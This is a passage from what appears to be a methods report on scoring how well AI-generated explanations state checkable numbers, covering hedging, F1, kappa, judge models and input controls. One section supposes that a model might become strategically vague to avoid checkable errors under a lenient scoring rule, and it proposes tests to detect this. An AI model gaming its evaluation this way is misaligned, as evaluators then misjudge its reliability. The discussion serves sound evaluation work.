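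Neither percentage measures qualitative hedging alone, because both also count parser misses, abstentions and unfilled templates. One model, Granite-Speech, sometimes returned the answer template unfilled. On the meeting recordings, it gave a number in only 11 of 2,880 outputs from the three prompts that named the quantities.

In every case, someone judging a score has accuracy figures that describe only a minority of the outputs. The remedies differ because an unfilled template is a failure to follow instructions, while "a fairly high voice" is a claim that could be checked.

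### General claims are more often true

Explanations can also be vague about topics instead of quantities. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that translates a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading, into ordinary text. One language model writes a description of the activations, and a second tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction but doesn't check whether the description is true.

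These descriptions often make claims about the text the original model was reading, and a checker can compare those claims with the text. The researchers had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the claims, judge whether the text supported them and classify how specific they were. For a passage about Korean historical records, the claims ranged from themes ("Joseon dynasty historical records") to named people and supposed quotations. The text supported thematic claims more often than specific details. Most false claims were still related to the passage. One description named a historical source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention.

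This pattern has two possible explanations, and both may apply. The activations may contain the theme more clearly than the details, so the describing model has to invent the details. A theme is also easier to get right because many passages fit it. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which suggests that the true claims carry information about the activations. But that trend was noisy, and the comparison was between true and false claims, so it doesn't show how much thematic claims benefit from being broad.

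Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions in the text. This is reasonable advice for finding hypotheses to test by other means, but it would be a poor scoring rule. If a true theme counted as much as a true detail, an explainer could raise its score by being less specific, for example by writing "moderate" instead of 0.38.

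### Hedging about the value and hedging about certainty

Qualitative hedging is easy to confuse with epistemic hedging, which uses words such as "might" or "possibly" to mark uncertainty. An explanation can contain either one without the other:

| | Gives a number | Gives only words |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses no uncertainty | "a debt ratio of 0.38" | "a moderate debt ratio" |
| Expresses uncertainty | "a debt ratio of perhaps 0.38" | "a debt ratio that may be moderate" |

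The phrase "a moderate debt ratio" is imprecise but expresses no uncertainty. Adding "perhaps" to a precise value, as in "a debt ratio of perhaps 0.38", does express uncertainty, but a number checker can still score the value as usual.

Recent evidence suggests that epistemic hedges barely indicate which claims are likely to be wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight language models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Raters coded each answer as hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely"), or in between, a group that included plain statements and words such as "likely".

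| | Share |
|---|---|
| Hedged answers that were wrong | 64.0% |
| Unhedged answers that were wrong | 40.2% |
| Wrong answers that contained no hedge | 75.3% |

Hedged answers were wrong more often, but three-quarters of the errors had no hedge. The AUROC was 0.56, so a wrong answer sounded less certain than a correct one only 56% of the time, counting ties as half. The study's figures imply that about 44% of attempted answers were wrong, and that discarding every hedged answer would have lowered that rate by only about four percentage points.

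The models' wording hardly changed when a missing detail in the question made a correct answer less likely. They asked for clarification or declined in about a third of these cases. When they answered anyway and got it wrong, they hedged 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for wrong answers to complete questions. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Coding such wording consistently can be difficult. The raters' agreement on the uncertainty categories was at first only 0.498, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. They agreed perfectly after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again, so consistent labels depended on applying the written rules carefully.

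Sadi and colleagues tested answers from general knowledge, and hedges might be more informative in explanations of a record in the prompt. They also didn't study words such as "moderate". Their results are a reason not to rely on "might" as a warning, and to record epistemic and qualitative hedges in separate columns.

### Strategy, learned style or proper caution

A language model that writes "moderate" instead of 0.38 may be properly cautious because it can't determine the value reliably. It may instead have learned a style that uses few numbers. Or the vagueness may be strategic, meaning that it appears where a number would put the model at a disadvantage, for example because a checker could mark it wrong. Training a model to improve a score that ignores missing values could be enough to produce strategic vagueness, without any conscious plan.

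The system that Lin and colleagues trained themselves is the clearest example of caution. When given a clip of two people talking at once, it declined to state pitch and four other voice quantities in 95% of cases, and in one example it explained that the overlap made them unreliable. When given a clean version of the same clip, it usually gave these values. The researchers had not told the system how much the voices overlapped, so it must have detected this from the audio.

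The system had learned this behaviour from its training examples, which gave no values for the five quantities whenever the voices overlapped for more than half of the clip. A learned habit can therefore also be appropriate. This one looks like caution because the system omits the numbers when the evidence is poor and gives them again when it improves.

Training can also make numbers more common. For CoLMbo-SV, Baali and colleagues gave numerals and comparison words such as "higher" and "lower" five times the normal weight during the later part of training. This should make a system more likely to include numbers and get them right. Two systems with equal access to the measurements could therefore state values at different rates because their developers wanted different kinds of report.

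Caution is a less convincing reason for qualitative wording in explanations of tabular predictions. The debt ratio of 0.38 is in the prompt, and the language models that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested correctly copied at least 96% of the values they quoted. Style seems a more likely reason, especially as their prompt asked for a coherent story without tables or lists. But they scored the narratives only as written, so their data can't show why a particular value is missing.

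A follow-up experiment could help to separate the possibilities. The evaluator would return to System B's eight "moderate" cases and require a number for each:

| Result | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| Most of the eight numbers are wrong | Caution |
| Most are right, and B is equally vague whatever the stakes | Learned style |
| Most are right, and B is vaguer when a number would count against it | Strategy |

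To tell whether vague wording is a matter of style or a strategy for avoiding detectable errors, the evaluator also has to vary the model's incentive to avoid exact numbers. One version of the prompt could say that an auditor will check every number, and another that nobody will. Alternatively, the evaluator could train two copies of the same model, one with a score that ignores missing values and one with a score that penalises them. If only the first copy became vaguer, and mainly on values it tended to get wrong, the scoring rule would be the likely cause.

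None of these results would be conclusive. Asking for a number changes the task, and a model might look up a value only when the prompt requires one. A model might also detect the test and behave differently. But the experiment would still be much more informative than the wording alone, because the word "moderate" is the same in all three cases.

### Whether vague answers earn more trust

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, cite research showing that people in organisations use ambiguous statements on purpose, and earlier work finding that such vagueness helps preserve the speaker's credibility. They tested whether vague wording would also affect trust in AI-generated text.

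Their 148 participants, all employees of one company, read short biographies written by ChatGPT. On average, 43% of the claims in the original biographies were false. One group saw the original text, and other groups saw versions that highlighted the false claims, highlighted the true ones, removed the false ones, or made the false ones vague. For example, a false claim that a man had moved to Paris in 1950 became a claim that he had moved to another country in the 1950s. The researchers checked the vague versions by hand to make sure they contained no false claims.

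| | Original | False facts highlighted | False facts removed | False facts made vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Perceived correctness (1–5) | 3.15 | 2.78 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Correct judgements about a related statement | 78% | 66% | 86% | 90% |
| Participants' use of the reference link | 58% | 37% | 59% | 56% |

Participants who read the vague biographies trusted the system more than those who read the originals, and didn't rate the biographies as significantly less complete. They were also significantly better at judging whether a related statement was true than participants who saw the false facts highlighted, but their advantage over those who read the originals was not statistically significant.

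The vague biographies were more accurate than the originals because the researchers had replaced only facts they knew to be false, so the additional trust in this study was largely deserved. Removing those facts altogether raised trust by the same amount, which suggests that trust rose because the errors were gone rather than because the wording was vague.

When an explanation's debt ratio is correct, replacing it with "moderate" removes accurate information and adds none. If the record shows a ratio of 0.48 and the lender's limit is 0.45, the word may also hide the reason for the refusal. Do and Geyer had no group that read vague versions of true facts, so their results don't show whether readers would notice the loss or trust such an explanation just as much.

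## Scoring qualitative claims and missing values

The easiest way to stop missing numbers from inflating a score is to report value correctness alongside the value-statement rate. Giving each qualitative word a range of values takes more work, and asking the model again or having a second model judge the text takes even more. The evaluator also has to decide when to credit a missing value, since an explainer that can't determine a value is right to leave it out.

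### Combining correctness and coverage

In the earlier example, System A got seven of ten debt ratios right, while System B quoted two correctly and called the other eight "moderate". Precision and recall divide the number of correct values by different totals, and F1 combines the two:

- precision = correct values / stated values
- recall = correct values / all cases with a recorded value
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

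| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

F1 is low whenever either part is low. A plain average would give B 0.60, which hides most of the problem.

*Decoupling Perception from Description* includes a real example of a system like B. Eleven models described 2,000 time series, and each number they stated was scored from 0 to 1, with larger errors scoring lower. The last column below is the F1 computed from the published averages.

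| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGTime, the researchers' own model | 0.399 | 0.186 | 0.25 |
| Time-MQA-Qwen | 0.348 | 0.024 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.306 | 0.063 | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.179 | 0.141 | 0.16 |

Time-MQA-Qwen had the second-highest precision of the eleven, but it stated a recognisable number in only 525 descriptions. By F1 it comes tenth.

Recall can be too strict if a good explanation would leave some values out. When the researchers used a combined score to train CGTime, they capped the denominator of recall so that a description could get full marks without listing every statistic. In the loan example, if the prompt asks for the three most important features, the denominator should be three.

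F1 also encourages guessing. It can be rewritten as 2 × correct values / (stated values + all cases), and from this it follows that stating one more number raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For B, that chance is only 17%. If a wrong number does more harm than a missing one, as it might in a letter refusing a loan, the evaluator can use a version that gives precision more weight:

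- F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 0.5, stating another number raises B's expected score only if that number has a more than 44% chance of being right. Choosing β is a judgement about how much precision matters relative to recall, so both should appear next to any combined score.

### Giving each word a range

B gets no F1 credit for its eight "moderate" claims, even those that are true. To score them, the evaluator has to decide in advance which values each word covers. For a laboratory result, "normal" can mean within the laboratory's reference range. For a feature with no accepted limits, the evaluator can use percentiles, provided the comparison group is stated. "High" might then mean the top quarter of all applicants. Words such as "rising" need a minimum slope.

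Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, give a complete set of such rules. They studied which source language models follow when a written summary contradicts a series of numbers. They generated the summaries from risk values between 0 and 1, using fixed limits around a threshold of 0.5:

| Description of the level | Value | Description of the trend | Change per time step |
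|---|---|---|---|
| Low | below 0.30 | Weak | below 0.015 |
| Moderately below the threshold | 0.30 to 0.45 | Moderate | 0.015 to 0.03 |
| Slightly below | 0.45 to 0.50 | Strong | 0.03 or more |
| Slightly above | 0.50 to 0.55 | | |
| Moderately above | 0.55 to 0.70 | | |
| High | above 0.70 | | |

An evaluator can apply rules like these in reverse, turning each phrase in an explanation into a range and checking whether the recorded value falls inside it. The limits don't transfer, so a lender that refuses applicants with debt ratios above 0.45 would need different limits.

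When Carletti and colleagues gave models only the written summary, the models predicted very accurately which side of the threshold the next value would fall on. But in the main experiments that value was always at least 0.35 away from the threshold, so the result provides little evidence about how well models interpret wording for borderline values.

Fixed limits can give nearly identical values different labels. Under the table's rules, 0.299 is "low" and 0.301 is not. Ferson, O'Rawe and colleagues (2015) note this problem in *Natural language of uncertainty* and describe several earlier attempts to define words numerically. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defined "very likely" as a probability between 90% and 99%. The intelligence analyst Sherman Kent proposed that "probable" should mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, but his scheme had no phrase for a probability of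 15%. Few such schemes have spread beyond their original field.

The alternative is to measure how readers understand the words. Ferson and colleagues did this for numeric hedges, words such as "about" and "nearly" that modify a number. They showed online workers phrases such as "roughly 25%" and asked for the smallest and largest values each could mean. From 6,038 usable answers, they found that:

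- "about", "around", "approximately" and "roughly" implied similar ranges, so a checker can give them all the same tolerance.
- For a number with no hedge, 94% of answers allowed only that exact value.
- "Above" and "over" were ambiguous. In 42% of answers, "above 6.3" would exclude 6.3 itself.
- Nearly half the ranges for words like "about" were narrower than ordinary rounding implies. For "about 2300", rounding to the nearest hundred would allow anything from 2250 to 2350.

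The last result is a reason to penalize large errors even when an explanation says "about". The study didn't cover words such as "moderate", but the same method would work for them. An evaluator could ask 50 loan officers for the lowest and highest debt ratios they would call moderate, then count the word as wrong only when the true ratio falls outside most of their ranges.

### Correcting for chance

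Even when each word has a defined range, an explainer can score well by always using the word with the widest range. Suppose "low" covers the bottom 10% of applicants, "moderate" the middle 80% and "high" the top 10%. An explainer that always writes "moderate" is right 80% of the time without using the input.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the explainer used each word just as often but without regard to the case:

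- kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the explainer that always writes "moderate", both kinds of agreement are 0.80, so kappa is zero. Now suppose a second explainer varies its wording for 100 applicants:

| Correct word | Wrote "low" | Wrote "moderate" | Wrote "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (10 applicants) | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moderate (80) | 8 | 64 | 8 |
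| High (10) | 0 | 4 | 6 |

This explainer is right for 76 applicants, four fewer than the first. Its expected agreement is 0.14 × 0.10 + 0.72 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.10 = 0.604, which gives a kappa of 0.39. It tracks the inputs better than the first explainer, because it identifies 12 of the 20 unusual applicants and the first identifies none.

The words have an order, so calling a low ratio "high" is a worse mistake than calling it "moderate". Weighted kappa accounts for this by giving partial credit for near misses. Kappa, weighted or unweighted, covers only the cases where the explanation uses a word from the list, so the evaluator should report the number of such cases. Kappa also depends on how common each category is, which makes comparisons between features unreliable.

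### Counting hedge words

Counting hedge words requires neither ranges nor an input record. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) uses such a count to test whether five models explain the same decision differently when only the person's name changes. Each hedging phrase gets a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its strength. The score, called hedging density, is the sum of these weights divided by the number of words in the explanation. A 50-word explanation with one phrase of weight 3 and one of weight 1 scores 4/50, or 0.08.

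Across 400 pairs of explanations, the average difference was 0.0096, or about one extra weak hedge per 100 words. Veldanda reports this as a large and highly significant effect. However, the test used absolute differences, which can't be negative, so almost any variation between two texts would produce a significant result. Comparing pairs of names from the same demographic group would show how much variation is normal.

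The main limitation of hedging density as a measure of groundedness is that it counts only words that express uncertainty, so a phrase like "a moderate debt ratio" does not raise it. Veldanda also excluded factual correctness because there was no ground truth at the scale of the study. An explanation can therefore score zero and still be vague, wrong or both.

Numeric hedges such as "about" should also stay out of the count. Ferson and colleagues distinguish them from "shields" such as "I think" and "probably", which weaken a whole statement. An explanation that rounds 0.384 to "about 0.38" still contains a usable number, and penalising "about" would discourage honest rounding.

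Hedge counts are more informative when separated by type. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) asked nine language models to defend their verdicts on moral dilemmas and had two of the nine, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score the defences. They separately counted four kinds of marker: words such as "might", expressions of personal doubt, contrasts such as "however", and limits on scope or frequency. Weak defences were associated with epistemic hedging but not with length. This correlation may partly arise because the scoring models marked down hedged language itself.

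Hedge counts are best for finding explanations to check more closely. The gap between the mention rate and the value-statement rate measures qualitative hedging more directly, because it counts features mentioned without a number, whatever words the explanation uses.

### Asking again for a number or a range

A follow-up question can show whether a system that gave a vague answer could have given a precise one. Suppose B is asked for a number for each of its eight "moderate" applicants and gets six right. Its recall rises from 0.20 unprompted to 0.80 prompted, compared with 0.70 for A. B reads the ratios at least as well as A but usually doesn't report them. If B got only one of the eight right, its prompted recall would be 0.30, and it would have been using "moderate" for ratios it mostly couldn't read.

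Sometimes a range is a fairer request. The evaluator then needs a score that penalises both misses and uselessly wide ranges. The interval score is a standard choice, and lower is better. For ranges meant to contain the true value 80% of the time, it is:

- interval score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the range misses the true value

If the true debt ratio is 0.38, the range 0.35–0.45 scores 0.10. The range 0–1 is certain to be right but scores 1.00. The range 0.40–0.45 is narrow but misses by 0.02, so it scores 0.05 for its width plus a penalty of 0.20 for the miss, a total of 0.25.

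The form of the question can affect the answer. When Lin and colleagues included a worked example in their prompt for acoustic measurements, Granite-Speech returned the example's numbers. A follow-up question should therefore avoid plausible sample values. It also helps to ask some questions in a new conversation, so that the model can't simply choose a number to fit its earlier use of "moderate".

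A correct follow-up answer may not reflect what the first explanation was based on, because the model may have ignored the ratio when it wrote "moderate" and looked it up only when asked. Henselmans and colleagues found a related gap between the reasoning a model produces before a verdict and the justification it gives afterwards. They classified both by type of argument, such as an appeal to consequences or to an established rule, and the types differed on at least 20% of dilemmas in every model they could test. A single judge model did the classifying, so inconsistent labels may account for some of the difference. The evaluator should report follow-up answers separately and not use them to fill in missing values in the original score.

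### Using a judge model

A judge model can handle wording that isn't on any list, but its accuracy has to be measured first. In *TSQueryBench*, Sivalingam, Mandal and colleagues (2026) tested six language models as judges of statements about time series. They built 500 artificial series and wrote three explanations of each: a correct one, one with the right pattern but altered numbers, and an incorrect one that, for example, denied an obvious spike.

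| Task | Accuracy of the six models | Accuracy by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Write a correct explanation | 0.13–0.38 | close to 0 |
| Choose the correct explanation from three | 0.41–0.84 | 0.33 |
| Label a single explanation as correct, partly correct or incorrect | 0.29–0.72 | 0.33 |

Sivalingam and colleagues conclude that models judge such explanations more reliably than they write them. The gap was largest for changes in volatility, where no model wrote a correct explanation more than 4% of the time but the best model labelled explanations correctly 72% of the time.

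The conclusion overstates how well some of the judges did. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 29% of explanations correctly and Claude 3 Haiku 35%, while guessing would get about a third right. On four of the ten question types, Haiku scored exactly 0.33, the score it would get by giving every explanation the same label. The comparison with writing also favours judging, because a judge can get some labels right by guessing. Most of the models were small or old, so current frontier models may do much better, but an evaluator would have to test them.

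The test explanations had weaknesses as well. The researchers deliberately gave the incorrect ones wordy, hedged language, so a judge could have rejected some of them by style alone. They altered each number in the partly correct ones by a random amount of up to 15%, so a third of the altered numbers were within 5% of the truth. In one example, an increase of 451.5% became 470.4%, which a judge that allowed for rounding might reasonably accept.

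In the BEDTime benchmark (Sen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025), models were given a time series, either as numbers or as a plot, and judged whether a purely qualitative description of its shape was true. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini with a plot, was right 97% of the time on one artificial dataset, 79% on stock prices and 69% on the heart rates of newborns, where guessing would give 50%. The false descriptions came from the most dissimilar series in each dataset, so subtler errors would probably be harder to detect. The same model did worse on all five datasets when it was given only numbers, so a judge checking claims about shape should be given a plot.

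On the heart-rate data, the model's accuracy was 69% when it judged a single description and 98% when it chose the true one from four. An evaluator usually has only one explanation to check, so 69% is the relevant figure.

Sen and colleagues also scored descriptions that the models wrote themselves, using an entailment model, which estimates whether one text must be true if another is. The direction of the check matters for vague claims, because "the debt ratio is 0.38, which is in the moderate range" entails "the debt ratio is moderate", but not the reverse. Checking whether the record entails the explanation measures whether the explanation is true, while checking the reverse measures how much of the record the explanation conveys.

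The two directions of entailment can rank systems differently. Descriptions by ChatTS, a model built for time series, entailed the reference description 23.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4o without a plot. The reference entailed GPT-4o's descriptions 6.2% of the time and ChatTS's 2.7%. Sen and colleagues report that the entailment model, GPT-5 and human raters all ranked the systems in the same order, but the human ratings covered only three systems, including these two. They also warn that entailment models can be sensitive to numbers, so a rule should still check each number against the record.

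A judge is easier to audit when it answers small questions. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) checked explanations of photographs this way. By default, GPT-4o turned each explanation into yes-or-no questions about visible details and answered them from the image. The score, called visual fidelity, is the share of "yes" answers. Expert annotators reviewed 210 of the questions and found that 95.2% were properly grounded and 95.0% of the answers were correct.

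Agreement on whole explanations was lower. After the researchers converted the scores to pass or fail, the kappa between the automatic score and each of two experts was about 0.5, compared with 0.68 between the experts. An evaluator who needs a verdict on each explanation should therefore audit the verdicts as well as the individual answers.

In the loan example, the questions have to include the ranges, as in "Is the debt ratio between 0.20 and 0.45?" Without the range, the judge would have to decide what counts as "moderate".

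Visual fidelity doesn't penalise omissions, so He and colleagues added a second score, contrastiveness. It hides any mention of the possible answers in the explanation, then uses an entailment model to measure how strongly the remaining text supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives:

- contrastiveness = support for the chosen answer / total support for all possible answers

In one example, a model said a photo was taken at noon and cited a clock on a building without giving the time it showed. The explanation scored 0.98 for supporting "noon" but also 0.72 for supporting "afternoon", the correct answer, so its contrastiveness was only 0.57. A loan explanation that cites "a moderate debt ratio" could fail the same way, because the phrase fits an approval about as well as a refusal.

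### Vaguer claims as larger sets of answers

Qualitative wording can be a reasonable response to uncertainty if the claim is no vaguer than it needs to be. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, NeurIPS 2025) treats a vaguer claim as a larger set of possible answers. "0.38" allows one value, "between 0.35 and 0.40" allows a range, and "moderate" allows a wider one. Each set contains the one before it, so making a claim less specific in this way cannot make it less likely to be true.

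Their method works in four steps:

1. Ask a model the same question 100 times and group answers that mean the same thing.
2. Start with the most common answer and add similar answers to form larger and larger sets.
3. Have a language model write a claim that describes each set.
4. Use questions with known answers to find how large the sets must be to keep the error rate below a chosen limit.

The last step uses Learn-then-Test. For each possible set size, this procedure tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the limit, and it keeps only the sizes for which it rejects that hypothesis. The guarantee applies to the average over similar questions, not to any single claim.

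When asked where the performer Pepi Litman was born, the model most often answered Kyiv, which is wrong. A broader claim, "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", was also wrong, but dropping "central or eastern" made it correct.

On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, a small Llama model became more accurate than GPT-4o once its answers were vague enough. The Llama model didn't know more than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2% with specific answers. Jiang and colleagues also measured how much information the claims added to the question. That amount fell steadily as accuracy rose, which accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

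A claim's wording doesn't always match the set of answers it was intended to fit. In a check of 53 claims, a human reader identified which of the sampled answers fitted each claim. The reader's choices had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.91 against the intended sets.

The evaluator can apply the same idea to report specificity by recording whether each claim is true and what share of all applicants it would fit. "Moderate" might be true in 90% of cases but fit 80% of applicants, while "between 0.35 and 0.40" might be true in 85% of cases and fit only 10% of applicants. The numeric range is slightly less reliable but far more informative. If the prompt gives the exact ratio, though, uncertainty is a weak reason to use either description.

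### When leaving out a value is right

Sometimes no wording would be both informative and reliable, and the explainer should give no value. Lin and colleagues' system usually withheld five voice quantities when two people talked at once. There is good evidence that this was justified for at least two of them, jitter and shimmer. When the researchers ran measurement software on the mixed recordings, its readings of both had no detectable relation to the true values. Every withheld value would still lower the system's F1 score.

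An evaluator can use a risk-coverage curve to credit a system for leaving out values it is unsure about. Coverage is the value-statement rate, and risk is the average error among the stated values. To draw the curve, the evaluator ranks the values by the system's confidence, withholds the least confident ones first, and records the risk at each level of coverage.

Suppose System A attaches a confidence to each of its ten debt ratios, three of which are wrong. Here risk is the share of stated ratios that are wrong:

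| Coverage | Risk if the three wrong ratios have the lowest confidence | Expected risk if confidence is unrelated to error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Average over all ten levels | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The average approximates the area under the curve, and a lower area is better. Withholding values improves the result only if the system can identify which ones are likely to be wrong.

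The curve also allows a fair comparison with System B, which has zero risk at a coverage of 0.2. If A's confidence is informative, A also has zero risk at that coverage and can reach a coverage of 0.7 before making any errors, so B's perfect precision is no advantage.

Lin and colleagues' system predicts how uncertain each of its values is. The researchers set a separate uncertainty cutoff for each quantity on half of the test recordings, aiming to keep 75% of the values, and applied it to the other half. They repeated this with five different splits. On the mixed recordings, the fall in error described earlier held in every split for eight of the ten quantities. With the same cutoffs for mixed and clean recordings, the system withheld 36.8% of values on the mixed clips and 16.1% on clean versions of those clips.

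However, a simple linear model trained to predict errors ranked them at least as well as the system's own confidence did. In 50 comparisons on the mixtures, the linear model was better in 33 and the system's confidence was better in none. Even after the system withheld some values, the remaining values for shimmer and pitch variation had larger errors than always stating the median.

Most explainers of loan decisions don't report a confidence, but an evaluator can still separate justified omissions from unjustified ones if the input record shows which values the model received. If the debt ratio was in the prompt, leaving it out is an unjustified omission. If the account age was not, giving no number is correct and giving one is a fabrication or a guess. The evaluator then calculates the share of missing values separately for values the model received and values it didn't. If the two shares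 are equal, the explainer's omissions don't depend on whether it received the values. Lin and colleagues' system stated the five voice quantities in 95% to 99% of clean clips, so its omissions depended strongly on whether the recording allowed a measurement.

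## Separating reading from copying and guessing

A system can quote a correct value without measuring it. Suppose the loan-risk model receives a year of an applicant's bank transactions, and the prompt also contains a summary line that lists her debt ratio as 0.38. If the explanation includes "a debt ratio of 0.38", the model may have calculated the ratio from the transactions (reading), repeated it from the summary line (copying), or stated a ratio typical of applicants (guessing). A match rate counts all three as correct.

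When the prompt contains the feature values as text, as it does in most explanations of SHAP tables, copying isn't a fault because the task is to repeat the right number. Whether the system copied a value matters when a developer claims that it can hear, see or calculate that value, or plans to run the system later without the text.

### A control for each source

Each control changes the input and checks whether the quoted number changes with it.

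| Change | If the model reads | If it copies | If it guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the number: delete the summary line | Still correct | Loses the correct value | As accurate as before |
| Swap the input: keep the line but use another applicant's transactions | Gives the other applicant's ratio | Still gives 0.38 | Still gives a typical ratio |
| No input: delete the line and the transactions | Loses the correct value | Loses the correct value | As accurate as before |

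Real systems mix the three. Suppose a model quotes the ratio correctly for 90 of 100 applicants with everything in the prompt, for 55 without the summary line, and for 40 without the transactions either. Guessing accounts for 40 correct ratios, so the transactions add only 15. As a share of the possible improvement over guessing, that is:

- (score without the number − no-input score) / (1 − no-input score) = (0.55 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.25

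The drop from 90 to 55 shows that the summary line helps, but not how often the model copies it. The model might copy the line for every applicant, including those whose ratio it could have calculated. To find out, the evaluator can change the ratio in the line to 0.52 and leave the transactions unchanged. If the explanation gives 0.52, the model copied the line. If it gives 0.38, the model probably read the transactions.

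Swapping an input is often better than deleting it, because a model may refuse to answer when an input is missing. The two applicants need clearly different ratios, or the result won't show which input the model used. The shuffled control for mentions takes less compute than swapping, because it only rescores existing text against another record and doesn't require running the model again.

The no-input model should produce the right kind of report, since one that produces no numbers is too easy to beat. It can also do better than the constant-predictor floor, because a model that sees the applicant's age and job could guess a different income for each person.

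One run per case may not be enough. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests whether supplied information influenced an answer by asking the question four more times without it. In a sample of 50 responses that wrongly credited the information, the model repeated its original answer all four times in 33 cases and three times in 14. In each of those 14 cases, a single repeat would have had a one-in-four chance of producing a different answer, which would have made the information look essential.

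### CoLMbo-SV with and without its measurements

When Baali and colleagues compared voice-report systems, they kept the acoustic measurements out of the competing systems' prompts and checked that those prompts contained no digits. They consider it fair that CoLMbo-SV receives the measurements, because its software computes them from the recordings. That is reasonable for the system as a whole, but its language model only has to copy the measurements it is given.

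They also trained versions of CoLMbo-SV that received the measurements in a different form or not at all, and scored them on the same 600 pairs of recordings.

| Version | Measurements supplied | Numbers matched | Reports with at least half matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first training stage | None | 0.639 | 89.0% |
| After the second stage | None | 0.631 | 88.2% |
| Also trained to begin with a list of values | None | 0.658 | 90.3% |
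| The same, with measurements as vectors | Eight learned vectors | 0.686 | 95.0% |
| CoLMbo-SV | Text | 0.820 | 100% |

Taken alone, the 0.820 score overstates how much of its report the system measures, because the version that had to invent its list of values already scores 0.658. The text adds 0.162, which is 47% of the possible improvement over that baseline.

The learned vectors add only 0.028, about the same as the spread among the three versions without measurements, so this is weak evidence that the vectors helped. Yet the vectors did contain the values, since a separate network could recover them. For two recordings with average pitches of 146.4 and 356.1 Hz, the version with vectors wrote 111.2 and 206.2 Hz, while CoLMbo-SV wrote both values exactly. A language model can therefore receive information without reporting it correctly.

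After training on the same data, Qwen2-Audio matched 67.1% of its numbers, only about one point more than the baseline, the version of CoLMbo-SV that had no measurements and invented its list. The two models write very different reports, so the comparison is rough, but 67.1% is not good evidence that Qwen2-Audio measures voices.

Baali and colleagues don't explain why the score is so high without measurements. Two causes seem likely, though both are inferred from the design. The first is the loose matching rule, which accepts a number close to any of the 36 values from the two recordings. A report that always gave 1,800 Hz for the second formant (a resonance of the vocal tract) would be marked correct whenever the true value was between about 1,715 and 1,894 Hz.

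Second, these versions still received a speaker embedding for each recording, a list of numbers that helps tell speakers apart. From the embeddings, a simple classifier could identify which of two recordings had the higher average pitch with 90.5% accuracy when the difference was large, so the language model may have roughly read some values from them too. Because the model still had this input, the versions control only for missing measurements.

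An evaluator could separate the two causes by giving embeddings from a different pair of speakers to the version without measurements, then scoring its report against the original pair. If the score stayed near 0.66, typical values and loose matching would explain nearly all of it.

The score of 0.820 is also low for a system that can copy. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the training reports with the measurements in its prompt, on average only 0.4% of the numbers in each report failed the same check. CoLMbo-SV's score may be low partly because of a setting that stops it from repeating phrases. In a test of the version with learned vectors on 200 pairs, the score was 0.740 without such a setting and 0.678 with the strictest one. That difference is larger than the apparent benefit of the vectors, so versions should only be compared under the same settings.

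Baali and colleagues also put the measurements into the trained Qwen2-Audio's prompt to estimate how high a system could score by copying. They report the score as 0.734 in their table and 0.823 in their text. The lower figure is well below CoLMbo-SV's score and the higher one is level with it, so the result doesn't support a conclusion either way. With the measurements in its prompt, Qwen2-Audio also failed to reach a verdict in 72% of reports.

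### Time series as numbers and as plots

A model can receive a time series as a list of numbers, a plot, or both. In CaTS-Bench, Zhou and colleagues illustrate the effect of removing the list with one example, in which LLaVA 1.6 described an index of the land, labour and materials used in El Salvador's agriculture from 2009 to 2018.

| | With the numbers | Without the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | Right value (102.48), wrong year (2018 instead of 2017) | Wrong year (2014) |
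| Other errors | Moves a dip from 2014 to 2016 | Invents a value of 90.5 for 2009 |

The model had the plot both times. With the list, it copied a real value but attached it to the wrong year. Without the list, it made up a plausible value. A single example can't show how often either error happens.

In a small test of the captions used as training data, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote captions with and without metadata, which included the units, the location and precomputed statistics. With the metadata, 49 of 50 captions were free of factual errors, compared with 5 of 50 without it. However, in the main benchmark, the same model got 99% of its stated maxima and 89% of its stated means right with no precomputed statistics for the series, though it did have long-term averages for comparison. The missing long-term figures may therefore account for much of the drop, since a model can't calculate a country's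 historical average from a ten-year excerpt.

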